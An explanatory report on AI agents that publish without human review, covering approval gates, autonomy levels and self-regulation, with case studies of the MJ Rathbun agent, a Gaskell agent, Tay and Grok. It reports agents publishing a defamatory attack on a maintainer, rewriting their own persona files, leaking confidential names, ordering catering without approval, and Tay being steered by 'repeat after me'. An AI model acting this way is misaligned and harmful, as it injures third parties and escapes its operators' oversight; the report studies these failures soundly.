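# Letting AI systems publish on their own: the risks, and the limits of self-regulation

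## What does it mean to let an AI system publish under self-imposed rules alone?

A publishing agent is an AI system that can write and publish material without a person approving each item. It might keep a blog, post on a social network or send out a newsletter. The developer is the company or group that trains the underlying model. The operator is the person or organisation that gives the agent its accounts and instructions and lets it run. Many of the limits on publishing agents come from self-regulation, in which developers and operators write, interpret and enforce their own rules, individually or as an industry. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much such rules can prevent, and about how much the law behind them adds.

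### The basic terms

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in response to what it receives. Someone types a question, the model returns an answer, and the exchange ends. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over many steps and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". Rather than choose among the many other definitions, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set working tests in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. To count as an agent, a product had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things as well as look them up.

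In a tool call, the model writes a short structured request, for instance to publish a given text under a given title. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as more text. That software can therefore check a request before carrying it out.

The system prompt is text that an operator or product places at the start of the model's input, and it contains the standing instructions. Because the model processes these instructions as text, they influence its output but don't strictly constrain it.

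A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose developer has released the weights for download. Anyone can then run and alter the model without restriction, and the developer can no longer cut off anyone's access.

### From a goal to a public post

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop wants a blog but has no time to write one. She installs OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* lists modest requirements: a paid key to a commercial model, a messaging account, a machine that stays on and some comfort with typing commands.

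She starts by writing the goal in a text file. OpenClaw's *Standing orders* describes such a file as a grant of "permanent operating authority" that sets out what the agent may do, what triggers the work, which steps a person must approve, and when to stop and ask. Once she has written it, she doesn't have to request each post.

The program then sends the file to the model, the model replies with a tool call, and the program executes it and sends back the result. This loop repeats until the task is done. In one run, the model might search for news about brake recalls, open two of the pages, save a draft, and publish it. The last step works only because the owner has stored credentials, a password or key that lets software use the shop's account. A post sent with a valid key looks to the company hosting the blog like a post from the owner. The blog is the channel, the place where strangers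 and search engines find the text.

To turn a single post into a publication, an agent also needs memory and a schedule. The model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent stores notes in files and reads them back at the start of each run. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent, "These files _are_ your memory." According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the timer runs outside the model and saves its jobs to disk, so a restart does not lose them. The timer keeps starting the loop, so the blog continues even if everyone forgets it exists. Large companies also sell scheduling. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs scheduled tasks on its own servers while the customer's computer is off. According to Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, a scheduled task on Cloudflare's platform can do anything a user's message can, including sending email.

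### Where the approval gate sits

An approval gate is a step at which a person must accept an item before it is published. In the shop's chain, the gate belongs between the saved draft and the call that publishes it. OpenClaw's documentation includes a sample order for blog content and social media posts. The owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval.

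On day 31 the model, the account and the schedule are the same as on day 30, but the owner no longer reviews the posts. Suppose the agent misreads one of its two web pages and writes that a rival shop, which it names, sells the recalled brakes. The owner knows the rival and would have caught the mistake in the draft and deleted it. Without review the claim is published, and the rival may well be the first person to notice. The agent also reads its past posts, so next week's run may treat the error as established. Removing review also raises the number of posts the agent can publish. One careful reader, at ten minutes a post, can check 48 in an eight-hour day. Without that reader, the limits are the cost of running the model and the number of posts the host will accept.

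The owner keeps some oversight, since the sample order has the agent deliver a brief every Friday and OpenClaw advises checking the logs weekly. But these checks can catch a bad post only after it has been public for days. Readers may not know to be wary in the meantime, because the same sample order contains the rule "Never identify as AI in public-facing content". Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents they studied also do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

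How the operator builds the gate matters as much as where she puts it. In the sample order, the gate is a sentence in a file, and it works only as long as the model's output conforms to it. Anthropic's *Hooks as approval gates* describes a stronger kind, a small program that blocks the agent's action until it finds a recorded approval. The strongest kind gives the agent no means of posting at all. Anthropic used this kind in 2026 for a newsletter by Claude Opus 3, a model it had just retired. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, staff read each essay and post it by hand. They do not edit the essays and have set a high bar for vetoing one, so the gate is hard to bypass but is meant to block essays only rarely.

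Operators still have a decent reason to do without gates. A shop owner who must read everything her agent writes saves only the time she would have spent typing. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, summarises a 2025 Oxford symposium where participants pointed out that an agent's usefulness comes largely from its autonomy, and that rigidly requiring a human in the loop often defeats the purpose of using one.

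### Degrees of autonomy

Between a drafting aid and an unattended blog there are several stopping places. Engineers have graded automation for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice back to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, defined by the part left to the user. Applied to the shop's blog, they look like this:

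| Level | The user's role | What happens on the blog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner writes, and the agent suggests wording on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Owner and agent divide the drafting, and the owner can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and writes, and asks the owner for preferences and comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything and stops only for sign-offs or obstacles |
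| 5 | Observer | The agent publishes, and the owner can read the logs or switch it off |

(Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a user who directs every step. Everywhere else the word has the wider sense given at the start, and the shop owner is the operator at all five levels.)

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. A very capable agent can be at Level 1 if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, correctly notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. This is little reassurance about publishing, since an agent can publish a weekly blog post with far less than full autonomy.

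Unreviewed publication can also happen at Level 4, not only at Level 5. At Level 4 the user specifies which actions need approval. If the shop owner lists payments and logins but forgets posts, her agent can publish text she hasn't read. Even if she lists posts, her approval can become what Feng and colleagues call rubber-stamping. After accepting forty harmless drafts, she may not read the next one.

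### Why a public post differs from an answer

Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot has at least chosen to ask a machine and can weigh the reply accordingly, but someone named in an AI agent's blog post has made no such choice. In early 2026, an agent published a hostile post about a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, who was neither its user nor its customer. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders had already drawn this distinction in *LLMs and Tool Use*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security. They judged that tools for looking things up carry a little risk, and that the ability to send messages beyond the immediate user carries much more.

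Publication is also hard to reverse. The shop owner can delete the post about her rival, but search engines, archives, feed readers and people who took screenshots may still have copies. At Level 5, the only control Feng and colleagues leave to the user is an emergency off-switch, which prevents further posts but doesn't remove those already published.

AI agents also make it easier to publish in volume. The labour of writing used to limit how much a malicious or careless person could publish. An agent does most of that work, and an operator can start a second blog by copying the files to a second machine. Many automated posts will find no reader, but a single reader can be enough to harm the person named in a post if that reader is an employer or a customer.

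### Four layers of self-regulation

The layer closest to the text is the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests or soften what it writes. Some developers also add classifiers that screen text, or watermarks. The trained restraint stays with the model wherever it is used. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so the training choices of three companies shape most of that market. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model may try to train the restraint away.

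The operator's instructions add another layer of rules: the system prompt, the standing orders and, in some agents, a persona file, a plain-text file that sets the agent's character and manner. Small differences in wording can change what these rules cover. OpenClaw's template for the persona file has the agent check before public actions "nobody asked for". The shop owner did ask for blog posts, so the rule appears not to apply to them. Another copy of the template has the agent ask before acting externally whenever it is in doubt, which would cover a doubtful post about a rival. Both copies also invite the agent to revise the file over time, provided it tells the user. An operator who relies on the persona file to restrain the agent is therefore relying on a text the agent may rewrite. OpenClaw recommends keeping operating rules in a separate file, though that separation is itself a convention.

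The developer's usage policy sets terms for everyone who rents the model, and the developer can enforce it by closing accounts. For the developer, the policy is self-imposed, since it writes, interprets and can amend the policy itself. For the operator, it is more like an outside rule, because she cannot waive it. She can, however, switch to another model or run an open-weight one, where there is no account to close.

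Industry pledges are the outermost layer. Companies sign them together, as with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and no outside body can compel a signatory to comply. The pledges do not bind the bicycle shop. Outsiders often cannot tell how the companies themselves are doing on safety, either. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index.

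### The rules that nobody inside can waive

An external constraint is a limit that the developer or operator cannot set aside, such as a statute, a court judgment, a regulator's order, or the rules of another company's platform. For example, the firm that hosts the shop's blog can take down a post even if the owner and the model's developer object. External rules are not always stricter than self-imposed ones. A shop owner who reads every draft does more than any statute would probably require, but she can stop when she gets busy.

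Some proposals fall between self-imposed and external rules. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", which a third party would issue after testing that an agent stays at or below a stated level of autonomy. A certificate would lapse if the developer gave the agent a new tool. It would bind developers only to the extent that a law or platform required it.

An agent bound only by self-imposed rules is a limiting case that is useful to think about but rare in practice. Kolt (2025) points out in *Challenges in Governing AI Agents* that developers already build agents under contract, tort and criminal law, and that defamation law still applies when a machine writes the text. Kolt considers it unsettled how these laws apply to agents, for example how courts will divide liability for an agent's harm among users, developers and intermediaries. Rules written specifically for AI are at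 an early stage. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that some risk-management practices are starting to become legal requirements in a small number of jurisdictions.

So the dispute is over how much the law constrains in practice. The law helps the rival shop only if someone there sees the post, works out who runs the blog, and finds a court or a host that will act before the claim has done its damage. If those steps are quick and cheap, the operator has reason to keep her gate even if no statute mentions one. If they are slow, or the operator is anonymous, only the four inner layers in effect constrain the agent.

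## How can one unsupervised agent harm a person?

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the matplotlib library as a volunteer. The agent's operator was anonymous, and for six days no outsider knew who could switch it off. The case is unusually well documented because most of the agent's actions were public on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers keep their code, and the operator later described how it ran. However, some of the evidence comes from the operator, whom nobody has identified.

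### From rejected code to a public attack

Fuqua recounts in *Agentic Smack Down* that on 10 February the agent opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. The change replaced one array function with a faster equivalent in three files. By the agent's own measurement, this cut the time per call by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

Shambaugh closed the request because the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and he had reserved the task for human newcomers, in keeping with matplotlib's rule that a person must take responsibility for any new code. He later explained that he had spent longer writing up the task than he would have spent making the change himself, because he wanted to give a beginner something to learn on. The maintainers then concluded that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth adding, so they would not have accepted the code anyway.

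The agent commented on the closed request with a link to an article on its blog about 30 minutes after the closure, according to *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer* by the blogger DeepakNess. A second post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the steps between the closure and the comment. The agent queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past contributions and found that he had made at least seven performance improvements of the same type. It based its case on one comparison, that matplotlib had accepted his 25% speed-up but turned down the agent's 36% one. It then published the article and posted the link under the closed request. The address was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted it again.

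The article was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's name in the title. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the agent accused him of prejudice, claiming that he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It also used personal information about him that it had found on the wider web. It left out the context that explained his decision and presented invented details as fact. The comparison of the two speed-ups probably made the rest more believable, because readers could verify it.

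In the second post the agent recorded what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It also published an apology with the same date, which survives in a copy cached by Longterm Wiki as *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The agent admitted that it had "crossed a line" and had been "personal and unfair", and it promised to read a project's policies before contributing. But it left the original article online, where anyone searching for Shambaugh's name could find the accusation without the apology. It also kept submitting code to other projects.

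### An operator who preferred not to be asked

Six days after the attack, the operator came forward, still anonymously, and called the project a kind of social experiment. Shambaugh published much of the statement. The agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files. This protected the operator's personal data, but not the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

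Most of the instructions concerned routine work. The operator told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set up its own scheduled tasks for checking mentions and answering comments. The agent was also told to maintain a website and to blog often about its work, including its dealings with people on GitHub. The operator wanted to read the blog instead of getting messages. The agent's progress reports were therefore public, and it published a complaint that an employee might have sent privately to a boss.

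The operator says their replies to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it went up. (One clause of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", which is probably missing a "not".) After the agent reported the bad reception, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

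### The persona file

The operator also released the agent's persona file, which opened by calling the agent "a scientific programming God". The file included instructions to hold strong opinions, stop hedging, swear when appropriate and champion free speech. A heading, "Don't stand down", introduced an instruction to push back against any person or AI system that tried to bully the agent.

There was one rule about conduct: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." The rule is very hard to apply to a draft because it doesn't mention any particular act, such as publishing an article about a private individual, that a model could check for. In its article, the agent described the closed request as discrimination. This made attacking the maintainer look like the "calling out" that the file encouraged, and most people approve of calling out real discrimination.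 The description was wrong, and a rule against being unpleasant does little to correct that mistake.

OpenClaw's stock persona file is milder than Rathbun's. It also encourages opinions, but it advises care with emails, tweets and "anything public", and Rathbun's file contains nothing similar. AZ Computer Guru's *SOUL.md* (2026), one user's copy from 24 March, already has this advice. Rathbun's operator started some weeks earlier, from a version that may well have had it too, in which case either the operator or the agent removed it.

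Nobody can say whether the operator or the agent wrote the lines about standing firm and free speech, because Rathbun's file kept the default permission for the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when those lines had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh sees signs of two writers. "Your a scientific programming God!" contains a spelling mistake typical of a person, while other lines read like a model's prose. The file did require the agent to tell its user about changes, but a notice is little use to an operator who barely reads messages. Saving a dated copy after each edit would have settled the question.

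Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file is. He found no sign of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its trained refusals, often through layers of role-play or strings of odd characters. He quotes another blogger, Theahura, who considered the configuration very tame. This is a problem for anyone relying on trained restraint to prevent harm. Shambaugh maintains that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked for it on their websites. But a direct request for an attack on a named person is easy to recognise. Rathbun's models received a combative persona, a standing order to blog and a rejected piece of code but, if the operator is telling the truth, no such request.

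OpenClaw's advice on personas would not have helped much here. The operator's only correction was to tell the agent to act more professionally, and OpenClaw's guide to persona files lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule that makes an agent bland. The guide also warns that the tone of public replies should fit the setting.

### How the pieces fitted together

None of the instructions told the agent to attack anyone, and each has a harmless use. The order to blog about its dealings on GitHub made the rejection a subject for a post. The persona set the tone, and its instruction to commit to a view made accuracy harder, since a model that must not hedge is less able to label its guesses as guesses. The search tools that helped the agent understand a bug worked equally well for researching a person's history. The agent also held the credentials for its own website,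 so it could publish the result immediately.

An approval gate would have paused the agent just before publication. Anyone who compared the draft with the GitHub thread would have learned in a minute or two that Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners, which refutes the charge of hypocrisy. It's much less certain that this operator would have checked, because the agent was already showing the operator comments and the operator kept telling it not to ask. Someone who answers that way might well approve drafts without reading them. Even so, the operator would have had to approve the article, and could not then have denied any part in publishing it.

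A written rule about asking first might have failed because of the same loophole as in the bicycle shop. An August 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default file for operating rules, lists public actions under "Ask first", but it also lets the agent freely send posts that the user has asked for. Rathbun's operator had asked for frequent posts.

### Did anyone tell the agent to do it?

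Much of this reconstruction relies on the operator's word. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, written before the operator came forward, said that public information could not show whether Rathbun was an agent acting alone or a person pretending to be one. The AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* page describes the article as "allegedly" the agent's. The software developer Willison (2026), however, thought the agent was autonomous enough to have responded to the closure by itself.

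After reading the operator's statement, Shambaugh weighed three explanations and put 75% on the agent having written and published the article without instruction or review. His strongest evidence is a record of the agent's GitHub activity, which he assembled with a method sent by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too fast for a person to have done them by hand. The blog posts read like machine prose, while the operator's statement has spelling errors and a different kind of apostrophe. Shambaugh adds that nobody had much reason to expect the article to go viral, and that a troll was unlikely to have had the agent apologise and then attack no one else.

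Within that 75%, he distinguishes two versions. In one, the operator wrote a combative persona file and neglected the consequences. In the other, the agent gradually made the file combative through its own edits. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them.

Shambaugh gave 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered the attack or watched it happen and approved. The operator is anonymous, waited six days to come forward and may have made up the persona file. The only public logs are of the agent's activity on GitHub, and the operator could have messaged it at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh suspects unconnected opportunists. He gave the remaining 5% to the possibility that a person was posing as an AI agent. As evidence, he notes that nobody had seen this type of attack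 before, and that a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots.

The 59 hours of steady activity and the speed of the research make it very unlikely that a person wrote the article by hand, but they don't rule out a one-line order from the operator at the right moment. Shambaugh's case against that possibility rests mainly on the operator's denial, the persona file, some comments by the agent and his argument about motive. The agent's comments are weak support because in one of them it also claimed to have deployed itself. The 5% for a human author therefore looks about right, but the split between 75% and 20% could easily be wrong.

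Shambaugh argues that it matters less than people think whether the operator ordered the article or the agent produced it unprompted. If the operator ordered it, then one person can now easily harass many others with little risk of being traced. If the agent produced it unprompted, then software attacked someone who stood in the way of its task, and anyone who wanted that behaviour could try to reproduce it. He is right as far as the victim is concerned, because the article is equally false and public in both cases. But the difference matters a great deal for prevention, because an approval gate helps a careless operator but doesn't stop a malicious one, who would approve the article. It would presumably also matter to a court deciding who was responsible.

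### What the damage came to

The documented harm is to Shambaugh's reputation and privacy. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where a discussion linked directly to its blog rather than to his own account of events or the GitHub thread. That fraction is rough because it is his impression of comments about himself. Some of these commenters may only have disliked matplotlib's rule. One commenter on his blog, for instance, thought he should have rejected the code because of its performance, not the contributor's identity. But the pattern he describes is what we would expect when few readers have time to check an article's claims and many see only the first version they are sent.

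He was also an unusually well-prepared target. He knew from the start that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to fear an obsessive stranger who might come to his house. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' databases and frozen his credit reports. And he could spend hours that same day writing a reply, which he believes has worked for now. Someone without the time or the technical knowledge would have been much worse off. But replying also drew far more attention to him. The Casualty Actuarial Society, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, describes his loss of privacy as "tremendous".

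Shambaugh worries more about AI systems reading the article. If a recruiter asked a chatbot to review his application, the chatbot might find the article and repeat it. He has no example of this, but something similar happened within days. On Friday 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica ran a story about the case with quotations from Shambaugh that he had never said or written. 404 Media reported that Benj Edwards, one of the story's two authors, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistakenly used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of the original words. The site withdrew the story the same day. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published that Sunday, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards".

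Ars Technica already had human review and a written policy against unlabelled AI-generated material. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* argues that several parts of the reporting process must have failed for the fabricated quotations to be published. Human review makes invented text less likely to appear but does not rule it out. It also gives readers someone to hold to account, whereas Rathbun's readers had no editor to complain to. At Ars Technica, the reporter apologised under his own name, the editor-in-chief corrected the record, and more than 1,300 comments appeared under the site's statement. Shambaugh regards this as an example of the system working.

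Ars Technica corrected its mistake by removing the whole story, which led some readers to conclude that the underlying facts were wrong. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly why it had retracted the story.

### Operators whom no developer supervises

Rathbun's operator set up the agent so that no model provider could follow its work. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, needed no such setup in 2022, when he trained an open-weight model on posts from 4chan's politics board, a forum notorious for racist abuse. The original model's developers had no account to close. Kilcher named his model GPT-4chan and had bots post its output on the same board. Hugging Face, which hosted the finished model, later blocked downloads, but the bots had already posted. Kilcher acted deliberately and under his own name, so his critics knew whom to address. Rathbun's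 operator may have intended no harm, but Shambaugh could not contact them while the article was spreading.

In March 2026 a Semafor reporter came across a milder case, in which the operator was easy to find. An OpenClaw agent named Gaskell, running on a model its operator rented from Anthropic, emailed the reporter to publicise a technology networking event. Seven agents were organising the event, overseen by three people. Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters but refused to name them, saying its outreach strategy was confidential. When the reporter asked for its raw logs, the agent sent the other reporters' names and some of their emails. The logs also showed that another agent had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

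Gaskell's confidentiality rule worked for one wording of the request but failed for another. Khubair Nazir, the 19-year-old student behind the project, told Semafor that the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation. Anthropic could in principle have closed his account, but an email that reveals a reporter's name looks much like any other email, and it's hard to see how a developer like Anthropic would notice one. The three overseers were best placed to catch the mistake, but the reporter found it first.

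Closing an account with one provider would have done even less to stop Rathbun, because its operator could have moved to the next provider in the rotation. Shambaugh points out that no central actor can shut such agents down, since they run on free software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He eventually asked the operator to switch Rathbun off, and its GitHub account became inactive.

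## What happened when developers let their own models publish?

The companies whose models MJ Rathbun's operator rented could not follow what the agent was doing. A developer that runs its own model on a public account does not have that problem. It writes the instructions, holds the password and can switch the account off at any time, so self-regulation ought to work best there. Microsoft tried running such an account in 2016 with a chatbot called Tay. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does so on a much larger scale with its chatbot Grok, and in 2026 Anthropic gave a retired model a newsletter.

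### Tay

Microsoft Research released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to chat in the style of a 19-year-old woman. Anyone could tweet at the account, and the program posted its own replies. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3, reports that Tay also used people's responses to refine its later conversation, so strangers supplied part of its training.

Users soon found a more direct way to steer Tay. If someone tweeted "repeat after me" at the bot, it posted the accompanying message under its own name, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016). eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours the account was parroting racially and politically charged messages and then producing its own.

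Microsoft deleted offending tweets as they appeared and withdrew the bot two days after launch. By then, according to the blogger Hobson, it had posted well over 95,000 tweets and gained more than 190,000 followers. Reading all the tweets at ten seconds each would have taken one person about 264 hours.

A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, took responsibility, writing that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee's explanation is better because hostile strangers were a normal part of Twitter and Microsoft had chosen to let them steer the bot. He promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate such abuse. Five days later, the company accidentally put it back online during a test, and it tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's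 *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Grok's posts of May and July 2025

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can tag Grok's account in a post, and Grok replies publicly. Musk controls both X and xAI, so one owner decides how the model works, what its instructions contain and which posts the network allows. Twitter, which Microsoft didn't control, could have suspended Tay, but no independent platform owner can do the same to Grok on X.

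On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. When a user asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, it replied with a passage about attacks on white farmers, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The posts stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, after ignoring reporters for more than a day. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the statement, which dates an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt to about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. An Associated Press report in Newsday attributes it to an xAI employee, without a name. xAI already had a review process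 for prompt changes, but the company said that it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to add checks so that no employee could alter a prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports both promises. The second is hard to tell apart from the rule that had just failed. It was also the second such explanation in three months, since xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out.

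The July episode was worse. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) recounts that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and that Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI attributed the failure to a different change. It said that an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought back deprecated instructions, which altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the bot. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

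Musk offered two other explanations. On 9 July he called the bot "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem in the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying trained model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* prints that post alongside xAI's statement. All three accounts could be partly true, since bad instructions and hostile users can both draw out material that a model absorbed in training. But they call for different fixes, and nobody outside the company could check which one was needed. Deleting old code takes an afternoon, while retraining a model takes months.

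The May reforms did some good, since publishing the prompts let reporters see the "politically incorrect" line. But a public prompt doesn't reveal other code that feeds text to the model, and if xAI's account is right, the July failure came through that code. Members of Congress wrote to xAI that month to ask which of the promised checks it had put in place, and whether testing before either update had shown signs of antisemitism (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

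In both months, xAI's own changes caused the posts, whereas outsiders had steered Tay. Each time, the company stopped the posts within about a day, with no regulator involved.

### The images of December 2025 and January 2026

On 29 December 2025, a Grok feature launched that let X users alter a photograph with a short written request. People posted pictures of others, who had no part in the exchange, and asked Grok to undress them. Grok posted the results on X.

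The most cited estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days and used AI to help sort them. They classed 12,995 of the sample (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of all the images, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

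With a sample this large, chance hardly affects the estimate of 3 million, which depends more on how the researchers defined a sexualised image. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* says they counted anyone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear, as well as images with bodily fluids. They did not assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some of the images may therefore be jokes that people made about themselves. Musk reposted a picture of himself in a bikini early in the trend. The estimate of 23,000 images of children has a larger margin of error, about a fifth either way, because it is based on 101 sampled images. The researchers also judged age by appearance, so the estimate doesn't establish that 23,000 images meet the legal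 definition of child sexual abuse material.

Other counts are lower. The New York Times's figure is at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* reports that the trend peaked at 199,612 requests on 2 January, according to Peryton Intelligence, a company that studies online hate. That peak is below the CCDH's daily average of about 270,000 sexualised images, so Peryton and the CCDH evidently counted different things. Perhaps one request often produced several images, or Peryton searched for a narrower set of phrases.

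### Which restrictions came before official pressure?

Almost every restriction came after officials had begun to act. The table sets the official steps beside the changes to Grok.

| Date | Official step | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| By early January 2026 | Paris prosecutors add the images to an existing investigation of X (2 January) | X removes the tab that displayed Grok's images |
| 5 January | The British media regulator, Ofcom, contacts X and sets a deadline of 9 January | |
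| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline expires | Only paying users can generate images through Grok on X |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | X announces that Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users |
| By October | Ofcom continues talks with the company | The separate Grok app and links block pornographic images for people with British internet addresses |

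Only the removal of the media tab may have been wholly voluntary. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* places it before Ofcom's first contact, but it is unclear whether it also came before the Paris prosecutors' announcement, which itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* reported on 2 January. The removal hid a gallery but left the feature running. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the dates of the two January limits, and Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026) gives Ofcom's timetable. In the same period, the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*, and Indonesia and Malaysia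 became the first countries to block the chatbot.

This order of events does not prove that regulators forced the changes. Newspapers, campaigners and politicians were also complaining, and xAI might have acted on their complaints alone. Ofcom says that xAI restricted the separate app after talks with Ofcom staff, though a regulator has some interest in taking credit. The later restrictions are better evidence because they applied only to people with British internet addresses, and British law is the most likely reason for that.

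The restrictions also did not fully work. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sampled images of children were still on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate app would still undress real people after X's announcement. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users told it the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the platform.

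xAI stopped the July 2025 posts after 16 hours, but it took 16 days to bar the editing of real people into revealing clothing. Part of the reason may be technical, since removing an instruction is easier than teaching a system to recognise a real person in a photograph. But xAI could have switched the whole feature off on the first day and chose not to. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Her argument fits the pattern, though it is a claim about motive that no court has tested. The antisemitic posts embarrassed the company and brought it nothing. The image feature was popular, and on 9 January xAI's response was to keep it for the customers who paid.

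### The official proceedings

By early December 2026 no regulator or court was known to have ruled on Grok's images.

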